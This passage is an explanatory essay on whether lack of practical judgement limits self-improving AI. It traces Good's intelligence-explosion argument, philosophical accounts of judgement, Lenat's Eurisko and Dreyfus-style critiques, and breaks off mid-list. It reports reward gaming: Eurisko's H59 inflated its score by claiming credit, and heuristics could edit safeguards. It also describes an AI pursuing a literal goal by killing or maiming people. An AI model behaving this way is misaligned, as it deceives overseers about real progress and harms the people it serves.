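# Whether practical judgement limits self-improving AI and the intelligence explosion

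## Good's argument and what practical judgement means

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems building better AI systems. In this loop, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or designs its successor, and the improved version then does the same. The British statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, stated the idea in its classic form in 1965. Critics have long answered that a machine can hold enormous amounts of data and still lack practical judgement, the ability to decide well in a particular situation that no rule or score settles. This includes deciding what to aim at and when to stop. If building better AI takes practical judgement, and machines lack it or acquire it slowly, the explosion may run slowly or never start.

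### The argument in steps

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences for the core of the argument. Spread out into premises, with one step that Good left unsaid, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
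3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Each of those machines could do the same in its turn, without the gains dwindling to nothing. (This is the unsaid step.)
5. People will at some point build an ultraintelligent machine.
6. Conclusion: an intelligence explosion will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 rests on an unstated inference. The first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who designed it, so it can design a machine better than any they could have made, and therefore better than itself. Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

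Good based premise 5 on a guess about cost. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the money. He thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century. The missed date counts against his timing but doesn't weaken the conditional part of his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

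Premise 1 matters most for the dispute about judgement because "all the intellectual activities" includes choosing a problem worth working on, noticing that an experiment has gone wrong, and knowing when to give up. A machine without judgement would therefore not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and a critic who says that ultraintelligent machines would lack common sense contradicts the definition. A critic can sensibly dispute premise 5 instead, which concerns how such a machine would be reached. The question there is whether a system that lacks judgement could start the loop, or keep it going long enough to acquire judgement.

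In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling, and that the world might have to settle for machines with "only a modicum of intelligence combined with an immense store". He expected even these machines to transform scientific research and trading, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the output would look uninspired compared with the work of gifted people. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

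Part of Good's confidence came from chess. In his 1965 paper, he granted that machines were faster and more accurate than people but less imaginative. But he argued that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, because ideas that take imagination for an amateur are routine for a master. He also saw that a program could win a hollow victory over a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, so he proposed shuffling the back-row pieces before each game to remove the benefit of "parrot learning". His argument has held up very well for chess. It applies less well to research, because the rules of chess determine who has won, and scientists have nothing comparable to determine which question was worth asking.

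### How later writers restated it

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) emphasised speed. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress much faster and to create still more intelligent entities on ever shorter time scales. But he did not think speed alone was enough. He suggested that a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, might never produce one human insight.

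The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, removed the argument's dependence on a single quantity called intelligence. His version needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G, and some other capacity H that rises once G has risen far enough. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If each generation multiplies G by 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers calls the assumption that the gains keep pace in this way the proportionality thesis, and thinks an opponent's most promising move is to deny it. If the gains were instead 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total would never rise more than about 21 per cent above the start. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes this kind of objection and calls the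 growth assumptions behind such arguments implausible.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the rate at which a system's intelligence changes as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the book, explains these as the effort going into the problem and the difficulty of making the system smarter by effort. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critical review, points out that Bostrom meant the equations "for illustration only". They can still help show that judgement affects optimization power, since a laboratory that runs a thousand pointless experiments uses many resources but applies very little useful effort.

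Chalmers's version of the argument is more exact about where judgement fits, and it allows two possibilities. Judgement could be one of the capacities H that people hope will rise along with G. Chalmers doubts that every capacity will do so, and suggests that intelligence may correlate better with the ability to calculate than with wisdom. Programming ability could then explode while judgement lagged, producing a formidable system with poor judgement. Alternatively, judgement could be part of G itself, because every round of designing a better AI system requires it. Only in that case would a lag in judgement hold back self-improvement, and evidence that machines are unwise about everyday life is not enough to establish it.

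Chalmers allows that a system far below human level overall could also start the loop if it were able to improve itself, though he finds it far from obvious that such systems exist. One of his examples is the "Gödel machine", a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it has proved that the rewrite will help. The design was purely theoretical when Chalmers wrote. His other, more indirect example is evolution, which produced human beings without any foresight.

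Evolution also took billions of years. Vinge points out that natural selection has to try everything out in the world, whereas people can run the "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. On this view, judgement reduces the number of trials needed. A system without it can still improve if trials take little time and few resources, and some reliable signal shows which ones worked. Where trials are slow, resource-intensive or hard to interpret, a system without judgement could improve so slowly that "explosion" would be the wrong word.

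### What philosophers have meant by judgement

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls practical judgement phronesis, which translators render as practical wisdom. He distinguishes it from scientific knowledge, which deals with what could not be otherwise and which a teacher can pass on by demonstration. Practical wisdom deals with things that could be otherwise, and especially with particulars. For example, he says that someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for a patient's health than someone who just knows that chicken is healthy.

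Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes from experience and so takes time. Aristotle uses this to explain why young people become excellent mathematicians but nobody can find one with practical wisdom. He also counts the choice of ends as part of practical wisdom. A clever scoundrel may reason flawlessly to what he wants, but Aristotle refuses to call this good deliberation because the result is a great evil. He is less strict about who can have practical wisdom, noting that people credit even some animals with it when the animals show foresight about their own lives.

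In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant gives a further reason why rules are not enough. To use a rule, a person must recognise that it applies to the case at hand. One could write a second rule for recognising such cases, but applying that rule would raise the same problem. A doctor can memorise the treatment for every disease and still fail to see which disease a patient has. Kant concludes that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

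Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), extended the point from rules to intelligent action in general. He argued that some know-how must come before any stated principle. If acting intelligently always required consulting a principle first, then consulting that principle intelligently would require consulting another, and so on without end. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this know-how tacit knowledge and summed it up by saying that people know more than they can tell. Cyclists, for example, stay upright by steering into the fall. A formula relates the curve they must follow to their speed and angle of lean, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

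Arguments like these count heavily against building intelligent machines by writing down a rule for every case. They count much less against a system that learns by practice, which Kant's wording leaves open. Ryle's regress concerns consulting a rule, and a brain obeys the laws of physics without consulting them. In the same way, a neural network that runs on arithmetic can follow rules without being subject to the regress.

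In a note to his 1962 essay, Good suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when it had made a decision whose logic its designers did not fully understand. He expected such decisions to come from reinforcement, that is, training by reward and penalty. This definition covers only the tacit side of judgement. By that test, every large neural network routinely exercises judgement, but a great many of those judgements are bad, and the argument about an intelligence explosion depends on machines making good ones.

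Common sense is the everyday form of practical judgement. It is the knowledge and inference about people and things that adults use without effort. For example, a person who goes out for milk and finds the shop on fire comes home without the milk, without needing to be told what to do in that case. Research taste is the practical judgement used in research to choose problems, choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from results. People can have one without the other. Aristotle gave the examples of Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew remarkable and difficult things but did not know what was to their own advantage. So a model's score on common-sense questions, whether high or low, is weak evidence about its research taste.

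How much judgement a task requires depends on how one can check the result. In a verifiable task, such as making software run faster without changing its output, a program can score the result quickly and reliably. Search can then largely replace judgement, because a machine can try a thousand variants and keep the best. In an open-ended task, such as finding out why a model misleads its users, deciding what counts as success is part of the work. Building a better AI system involves both kinds of task, because scores can measure much of the improvement but someone still has to decide which scores matter.

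### A small gain in one training run

A routine decision in AI research illustrates the difference between calculation and judgement. Suppose a researcher changes one detail of a small language model's training method, trains the model once, and sees its test score rise from 62.0 to 62.6 per cent. She can accept the gain as real, repeat the experiment or drop the idea.

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe also give different scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57, and a change that does nothing will show a gain of 0.6 points or more about one time in seven. If she tried twenty useless changes, each against a fresh run of the old recipe, the chance that at least one would show a gain that large is about 95 per cent.

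If she repeats the test until she has five runs of each recipe, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.25 points, and luck alone would produce a gain of 0.6 less than one time in a hundred. This requires eight more runs, so if each takes a day on the only machines available, she needs another eight days to test one small idea.

Statistics alone can't settle whether she should spend eight days repeating the experiment five times. She has to ask whether there is any reason the change should work, and whether the gain could simply have come from giving the model more training than before. She has to guess whether the gain would survive in a model a hundred times larger, where it would matter, and consider what else she could do with the eight days. A fixed policy of repeating everything five times would spare her the decision, but with twenty ideas it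 would take 160 days, mostly spent on changes that an experienced colleague would have rejected in a minute. She could add an exception for hopeless ideas, but she would need judgement to recognise them, as Kant argued we do when we apply any rule.

Decision theory has a formula for this, which multiplies the value of a success by its probability and compares the result with the cost. Good belonged to the school that reasons this way, and wanted to include the cost of thinking and theorising. But the formula requires the probability that an untried idea will work. Good identified the probabilities of events that have never occurred as a main difficulty, and connected it with intelligence, which some people define as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. Researchers estimate that probability largely through research taste. Those who guess better need fewer runs for each discovery, so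 taste can be partly measured even though nobody can write it down.

### The singularity paradox

Lack of common sense also comes up on the other side of the debate, among people who expect superintelligence and fear it. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) defines the paradox: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." His example is an order to make all people happy. Any human understands roughly what that means, but a machine might find that killing everyone trivially satisfies the order, since no unhappy people would remain. It might also consider forced lobotomies, surgery to fix a permanent smile on every face, or a daily cocktail of drugs. It would then pick whichever method was fastest or cheapest.

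A machine might know perfectly well what a speaker meant and still pursue the literal target of the request, because its training gave it that target. This distinction between understanding and aiming removes much of the paradox of a machine that can redesign the world but seems unable to understand a simple request. Aristotle's clever scoundrel likewise reasons well about means but has bad aims. Yampolskiy describes "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for machines that look out for humanity's interests, as an attempt to replicate common sense in the making of plans. That would remedy bad aims at least as much as bad understanding.

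If instead the machine cannot tell a happy person from a surgically smiling one, it is hard to see how it became so capable. The same weakness would spoil its research, because it would mistake a rising score for a better model, much as it mistook a smile for happiness, and its successors would get better only at scoring well. Some critics conclude that the danger lies with weak systems. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, similarly argues that the real and present threat comes from machines that are too dumb.

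Bad aims would not slow the self-improvement loop, but they would make the resulting AI dangerous. If the AI could not tell real success from apparent success, the loop would slow, perhaps to a halt. People who say that AI "lacks common sense" rarely specify which failure they mean.

### Four claims about machines and judgement

The objection that judgement limits self-improving AI covers at least four different claims:

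- Machines cannot have practical judgement at all.
- They cannot get it from data alone.
- They can get it only at the pace of experience.
- Whatever they may learn one day, judgement is the bottleneck: the part of the work that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the speed of the whole.

The claim of impossibility is old. Some versions appeal to Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, and others, like Hubert Dreyfus's, to what it takes to live in a world. Chalmers answers that the intelligence explosion does not require any particular type of machine. If brains work by some process that ordinary programs cannot imitate, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same process. He also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine that makes the right research decisions advances the self-improvement loop whether or not it understands them. One machine that repeatedly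 chose well in open-ended work, as judged by experts who did not know whose choices they were grading, would refute the claim of impossibility, though no number of failures could prove it.

Mind Matters' *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth* (2020) argued that neither classical programming nor data science could make any headway on common sense. Language models have since made a great deal of headway. A defender of the argument can still invoke what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. As *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* retells it, a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon but will never reach it that way. This objection can be tested. It holds if more data keeps improving models at verifiable tasks while their choices in open-ended ones stop getting better. Another useful test would compare a model that has only read about research with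 one that has made research decisions and seen how they turned out.

However, even a clear finding that data is not enough would not refute Good's argument, because he never relied on data alone. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does, and thought it would be easier to teach if it were something of a robot, since a robot's activity is concrete.

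Aristotle's remark that length of time gives experience is true of a person, who has one life to learn from, but machines could gain experience faster by pooling it. Good pointed out that they could communicate closely enough to act as a single machine, whereas human committees rely on speech. A thousand copies working for a day might then collect nearly three years of experience. Pooling saves time only when the results of decisions arrive quickly. If it takes six months to learn whether a decision was right, a thousand copies still wait six months, though they then learn from a thousand decisions. To judge the pace of learning, one would want to know how much a system's choices improve with each outcome it sees, and whether judgement gained from small, quick experiments holds good on large, slow ones.

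The bottleneck claim is the most modest of the four and the hardest to dismiss. It can hold even if machines already have some judgement and will gain more. If people must still make decisions that take up a tenth of a research project's time, then automating everything else, even perfectly, makes the project at most ten times faster. Vinge sketched an extreme case in which nobody manages to automate the complex design work behind better hardware, so the world has very powerful machines but cannot improve them further. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress.

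Exam scores provide little evidence about whether practical judgement is a bottleneck. Testing this requires studying how working laboratories divide their hours between deciding what to do and doing it, and whether discoveries come faster once machines do the second part. If a laboratory wrote ten times as much code and ran ten times as many experiments but learned new things at about the old rate, that would be strong evidence that judgement is the bottleneck, unless a shortage of computing power explained the result equally well.

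## Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb

Seven years before Good's paper, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked for programs with common sense and, as a separate demand, for programs that could improve their own way of improving. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958) defines common sense quite narrowly. A program has it if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it already knows and anything people tell it. In McCarthy's example, he is at his desk, his car is at home and he wants to be at the airport. From these facts, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive. This covers only part of practical judgement, since someone else has already decided that the trip is worth making.

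McCarthy listed five features that he thought a system would need to evolve human-level intelligence. One was that all but the most routine aspects of its behaviour must be improvable, and "in particular, the improving mechanism should be improvable". He also required that interesting changes in behaviour be simple to express, and warned that they are not in the known ways of encoding behaviour. He compared the problem to an animal whose genes are a set of blueprints. A random change to a blueprint would usually produce a wart, parts that don't meet, or a drawing that doesn't describe an animal.

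McCarthy put most of his effort into that problem of expression. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived a program whose mechanism for improving itself could also be improved, and he spent much of the next six years on the difficulty McCarthy had described.

### AM's discoveries in mathematics

Lenat had just built AM, a program that looked for new ideas in elementary mathematics. It started with set theory concepts and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding promising things to try. Each concept was a record with named slots, such as its definition, examples and worth. AM kept a ranked list of tasks, took the top one, ran the relevant heuristics, and added any new tasks they generated.

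AM made new concepts mostly by editing the definitions of old ones, which were short programs written in Lisp. The definition of "set of sets", for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that every member of it was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a definition of "list of lists", a broader concept. AM then looked for examples of the new concept and for patterns among them.

AM arrived at arithmetic by such steps. Lenat's chapter *AM: Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* also describes how AM discovered unique factorisation, the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. AM noticed such regularities but did not prove them. Lenat later discounted the discovery of arithmetic too, because he had given AM the notion of a "bag", a collection that can hold the same item twice. Bags are the natural way to represent numbers to be added or multiplied.

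Ken Haase of MIT, who built a successor program called Cyrano, wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and edits to them stopped yielding much of interest. Lenat first thought this was because AM had opened up new fields without finding new heuristics, or rules of thumb, suited to them, so he decided to let a program discover heuristics as well.

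### A heuristic that edited another heuristic

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stored heuristics in the same form as all its other concepts. Each heuristic had slots for when it applied, what it did and what it was worth, on a scale from 0 to 1000. One heuristic could therefore examine and change another, just as it could change the concept of a mathematical function or a spaceship.

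One of Lenat's examples concerns a heuristic called H12, and it goes like this:

1. H12 had worked many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded, so Eurisko added "generalise H12" to its tasks.
2. H12 had a quick first test of whether it might be relevant, which joined several conditions with AND. A further heuristic replaced the AND with OR, so that any one condition was enough, and saved the new rule as H12′.
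3. H12′ now passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than H12 and took about as long to check.
4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another was never to generalise the quick relevance test.
5. Most of these new rules were probably wrong or too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of taking effect and kept records of how it did. The rule about AND and OR survived, as did a variant of the one about the relevance test.

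The program had changed how it would make future changes, which is what McCarthy had asked for. Lenat had also stored Eurisko's control procedure, the loop that picks tasks and runs rules, as concepts the program could edit, but he reports that it introduced bugs whenever it tried to modify this code.

In mathematics, Eurisko examined a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, which people later confirmed. Eleven of the 200 were valuable new heuristics, though none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a very compact device that computes two logical functions at once.

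### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and fleet design largely decided the battles. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, along with a conventional fleet of twenty big, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that could explain who won. It turned each difference into a possible design rule, checked the rules against past battles, and built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.

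Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical battle, the enemy's twenty very large ships would sink about fifteen of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lose five of their own. After a few more exchanges, all the enemy ships were destroyed. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, unarmoured ship so agile that no normal weapon could hit it. Eurisko had added it after a lifeboat, the only survivor of a beaten fleet, proved impossible to hit round after round.

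Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game. The organisers then changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a completely different fleet that was fast and unarmoured.

Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours. About every twelve hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, Lenat went through the output, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gives himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and says that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. Lenat recognised the rest, and he sometimes caught flawed design rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before the program corrected them.

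Lenat also acknowledges that the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and crewed them with 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat thought the program found such tricks partly "thanks to its absence of common sense knowledge". Eurisko had few of the preconceptions that human players brought from real warfare.

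Eurisko's tendency to satisfy rules without serving their purpose also caused trouble inside the program. A new heuristic called H59 soon reached a worth of 999, and at first Lenat and his colleagues could not see why it was so good. Whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Modern AI agents exploit their scoring systems in much the same way. Heuristics could edit any part of the program, including its safeguards, so Lenat eventually protected a small core of code from their edits. Another heuristic held that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, but by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko chose to delete.

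### Three explanations for the stall

Lenat once thought that the root problem with these programs was a shortage of heuristics, but *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) instead emphasised representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas. Mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, because the language grew out of mathematics, so a small random edit to such a definition often gives another meaningful idea. Early versions of Eurisko, however, stored heuristics as large blocks of Lisp, some over a page long, and edits to these almost always produced meaningless results, as one would expect from McCarthy's blueprints.

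The solution was to break each heuristic into small pieces, with a slot for each kind of test or action. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, edits began to produce good heuristics again. But a set of slots that suits one field is too limited for the next, so the program also has to keep creating new ones. Eurisko did this to some extent, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

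Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, complained that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used AM to illustrate a habit of building big, impressive programs without stating clearly what ideas they embody. They didn't propose another explanation for AM's stall, but if outsiders can't tell which parts of a program produced its results, they also can't tell which part failed. Lenat agreed with their general point about how the field reported its research.

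One explanation, a lack of knowledge, shaped the rest of Lenat's career. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) that a program facing something unexpected has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject, and can do neither if it knows only its own specialism. A program that diagnoses skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles. It lacks "consensus reality", the things that everybody knows and nobody bothers to say, such as that water flows downhill. They admitted that they had less hard evidence for this than for the value of specialist knowledge, and so called it a hypothesis rather than a principle.

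In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) applied to Eurisko the idea that people learn mostly at the fringe of what they already know, so a learner who knows little learns slowly. He estimated that Eurisko knew about ten thousand things and that a six-year-old child knows about a billion.

### Cyc

Lenat had already acted on this conclusion. In 1984 he and a team began to build Cyc, a hand-written store of common knowledge. In his 1989 article he reported half a million entries and expected a hundredfold increase, to about 50 million, by the end of 1994. At roughly that point he expected Cyc to start learning mostly by itself and from online texts. Half in jest, he predicted that machines would begin to learn on 1 September 1994.

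The project fell well behind that plan. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms. These may not be quite the same unit as the plan's entries. Cycorp (2021), the company that develops Cyc, reported tens of millions of rules, near the size he had planned for 1994. It still described the work as a team "painstakingly identifying and formally axiomatizing" them.

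Cyc shows that people can write down an enormous amount of common sense in a form that a program can reason with. One example, from Cognitive World, is that if you own something, you own all its parts. Cycorp sells Cyc to businesses as a system that can explain its results and doesn't need a large volume of training data. Cyc did not become a machine that educates itself. Language models picked up much of consensus reality from ordinary text, without a hand-built store of knowledge. Lenat was probably right that a system needs a great deal of knowledge to learn well, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand before the system could read.

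### Was common sense the missing ingredient?

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, pointed out in *Lenat's AM program* (1987) that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three explanations. He suspected that all three were wrong about AM's success, and that AM's ways of combining concepts led it to an area with a lot of interesting mathematics. Some evidence came from Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, who had written a set of operations that, applied by brute force, rediscovered much of what AM had found, from addition to logarithms. If Dietterich is right, AM's early run needed very little judgement, and it may have ended only because AM reached the limits of that area.

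Eurisko's recorded failures do not look like failures of everyday common sense either. Knowing that water flows downhill would not have stopped it from changing AND to OR, or from rewarding H59. Lenat blames the bugs in its control code on "inadequate mastery of programming", which is specialist knowledge. In Traveller the lack of common sense helped, because a simulator could determine which fleet had won. The switch to smaller slots, which did most to revive the program, added no knowledge of the everyday world. That switch is the closest thing to an experiment in Eurisko's history, and it favours representation over common sense as the explanation for the program's limits.

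But people made most of that change, over several years. People also changed the representation in chip design. Eurisko began with the movement of charge through materials, until James Gibbons, the team's expert at Stanford, decided that this was too low a level and had the team describe conduction paths instead. Recognising that a vocabulary is no longer adequate, and choosing a better one, takes research taste. So the explanation from representation still requires judgement, though of a more specialised kind than Cyc would supply.

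Eliezer Yudkowsky's diagnosis is similar. In *Recursion Magic* (2008), he describes Eurisko as more recursive than humans or natural selection, but says it still "ran out of steam" because each improvement led to too few others. Eurisko therefore failed at the step that Good left unstated. Yudkowsky's other example is a compiler (a program that translates code) that repeatedly speeds itself up until the gain levels off at 25 per cent. He thinks Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

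Eurisko is therefore good evidence that the ability to rewrite one's own rules of improvement is not enough for an intelligence explosion. It is weak evidence that common sense is the missing requirement. It is somewhat better evidence that judgement is a bottleneck, since Lenat supplied so much of it each morning, but he built the program and was the only person who assessed how much he had helped.

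A direct test would be to run Eurisko without those inspections, then with a richer set of slots, and then with a large store of common knowledge, and to count the useful heuristics each time. The program was missing for decades. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how a programmer found it in a public archive of Stanford files in November 2023. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a copy that runs on present-day computers.

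## The argument that judgement comes from living in the world

Lenat thought people could give machines the knowledge they lacked by writing it down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought nobody could write down the most important part of what people know, because they get it by growing up with a body among other people. If he was right, a self-improving program would lack judgement however many facts it had.

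Versions of the argument differ, but most share this outline:

1. Skilled judgement rests on know-how that people acquire by living: by having a body, needing things and taking part in a society.
2. Nobody can fully express this know-how in rules or data.
3. A computer has nothing but rules and data.
4. Conclusion: a computer lacks skilled judgement, however much data it has.

This argument counts against an intelligence explosion only if building better AI systems takes judgement that comes from living in the world. The argument as outlined also doesn't distinguish rules from data. Rules cover only what an expert can put into words, but data can include records of what the expert did, so a machine might still learn know-how from examples when nobody can state it.

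### Dreyfus on rules and examples

In 1964 the Rand Corporation, an early centre of AI research, hired Dreyfus as a consultant. According to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020), the leaders of Rand's AI project called his report nonsense and argued against publishing it. When Rand finally released it, it became the most requested report in Rand's history. Dreyfus expanded it into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

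Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger, who argued that we understand what a hammer or a chair is because we grew up in a culture where people handle them. He and his brother Stuart also described how people acquire skills. Beginners follow explicit rules, but experts mostly respond to the situation without consulting them. An expert who tries to state the rules usually falls back to a lower level of skill. The brothers concluded that a program built from experts' stated rules would not capture what the experts could do.

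AI researchers reacted badly to this. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments". Papert's favourite example was Dreyfus's explanation of why a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots now play ping-pong, but Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of hand-written rules. A later assessment, *AI prediction case study 2*, concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be correct. They could then have watched for the cycle he described, in which early success led to excitement, then difficulties, then a stall. Eurisko went through much the same cycle.

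Neural networks, which learn from examples, were harder for Dreyfus to argue against. Dreyfus and Dreyfus had more sympathy for the school of AI based on statistics and inspired by the brain than for the one based on logic. But they doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as people do unless it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Any set of examples allows many generalisations, and what counts as similar depends on what matters to the learner. A child who burns a hand on a white stove will be wary of irons and candles, not of white refrigerators. Dreyfus still held this view in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), where he argued that a program would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our needs, pleasures and pains.

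This is the version of the argument that still matters, because it concerns data as well as rules. Its main difficulty is that people with bodies and needs wrote most of the text that language models learn from. People writing about burns mention stoves together with irons, so a model can learn to group them as people do without ever having been burnt. It is less clear whether that still works in situations nobody has written about.

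In 2012 Dreyfus applied his doubts to the singularity, a common name for the intelligence explosion and what follows it. He appealed to the first-step fallacy, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's phrase for the mistake of assuming that early success will lead to the final goal. Dreyfus compared this to expecting to reach the sky by climbing a hill. He saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. He attributed much of the excitement about the singularity to a religious longing to escape death by turning our bodies into information.

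The comparison with a hill is convincing because we already know that hills stop short of the sky. Nobody knows that AI has a similar limit, so Dreyfus needed a separate reason to expect one, and his reason was the argument about bodies and needs. The fallacy is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't support that argument. His remarks about religious longing don't support it either, since people who want to live for ever could still be right that a program can design a better program.

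### Fjelland's revival of the argument

Ragnar Fjelland, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, accepted that learning machines had changed the debate. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert Go players often choose moves by intuition and can say only that a position has "good shape". Fjelland granted that AlphaGo showed "that computers can handle tacit knowledge". One of Dreyfus's main reasons for saying that computers could not match people had been that they could not handle such knowledge.

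He replies that Go belongs to an idealised "world of science", which is very different from the world people live in. In the world people live in, we need to understand causes, and he thinks computers cannot do this because they cannot intervene to see what happens. He concludes that computers will never acquire humanlike intelligence unless they grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world.

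One of his examples is a neural network that was trained to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. The researchers had deliberately chosen pictures that would teach the network this mistake, to see whether people would notice it, which makes the mistake less damning. The example still illustrates why intervention matters. The pictures alone could not show that snow was irrelevant, but someone who could photograph a wolf on grass would have found out immediately.

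The claim that computers cannot intervene no longer holds for AI agents. An agent can change one detail of a training method, run the experiment and look at the result, which is an intervention in Fjelland's sense. Most AI experiments run on computers, so an agent doing AI research may need little access to the rest of the world. An agent still doesn't grow up or belong to a culture as a person does, so that part of Fjelland's argument still holds. But it supports a conclusion about humanlike intelligence, which a good AI researcher may not need.

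### Knowing what is worth doing

In *Where lies the grail?*, the philosophers Hasselberger and Lott (2023) ask what human-level AI would consist of, leaving aside whether it is possible. They require a machine to engage in the same kinds of intelligent activity as a person, but not to work like a brain.

They reject what they call the "Swiss Army Knife Model", in which general intelligence is just a large enough collection of separate abilities. The chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Kasparov could also make a sandwich, form a family and speak out against corruption in Russia. Adding a sandwich-making program to Deep Blue would not make it much more like him. The rules of chess specify the goal and limit what could be relevant to it, but ordinary life has no such rules.

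Hasselberger and Lott distinguish "efficient task-completion" from "intelligent engagement in activity". To visit a friend in hospital well, for instance, someone has to understand the point of visiting and judge what that requires that day, which might be talking, sitting quietly or bringing a phone charger. Finishing sooner does not make the visit better. Hasselberger and Lott connect common sense with practical wisdom, or good judgement about how to act and live well, whereas many writers treat it as a stock of everyday physics and psychology.

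If they are right, a machine could complete a very wide range of tasks and still lack common sense. It might still be able to improve itself, because much AI research consists of completing tasks towards a goal that someone else has set. The lack of common sense would matter in projects whose aim changes as people learn more, because somebody would have to notice that the original question no longer made sense. If only people could do that, the work would have to wait for them.

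### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think Dreyfus was right, but they rely on mathematics rather than on Heidegger. The argument of Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, has five main steps:

1. The only way to build a machine as intelligent as a person is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
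2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
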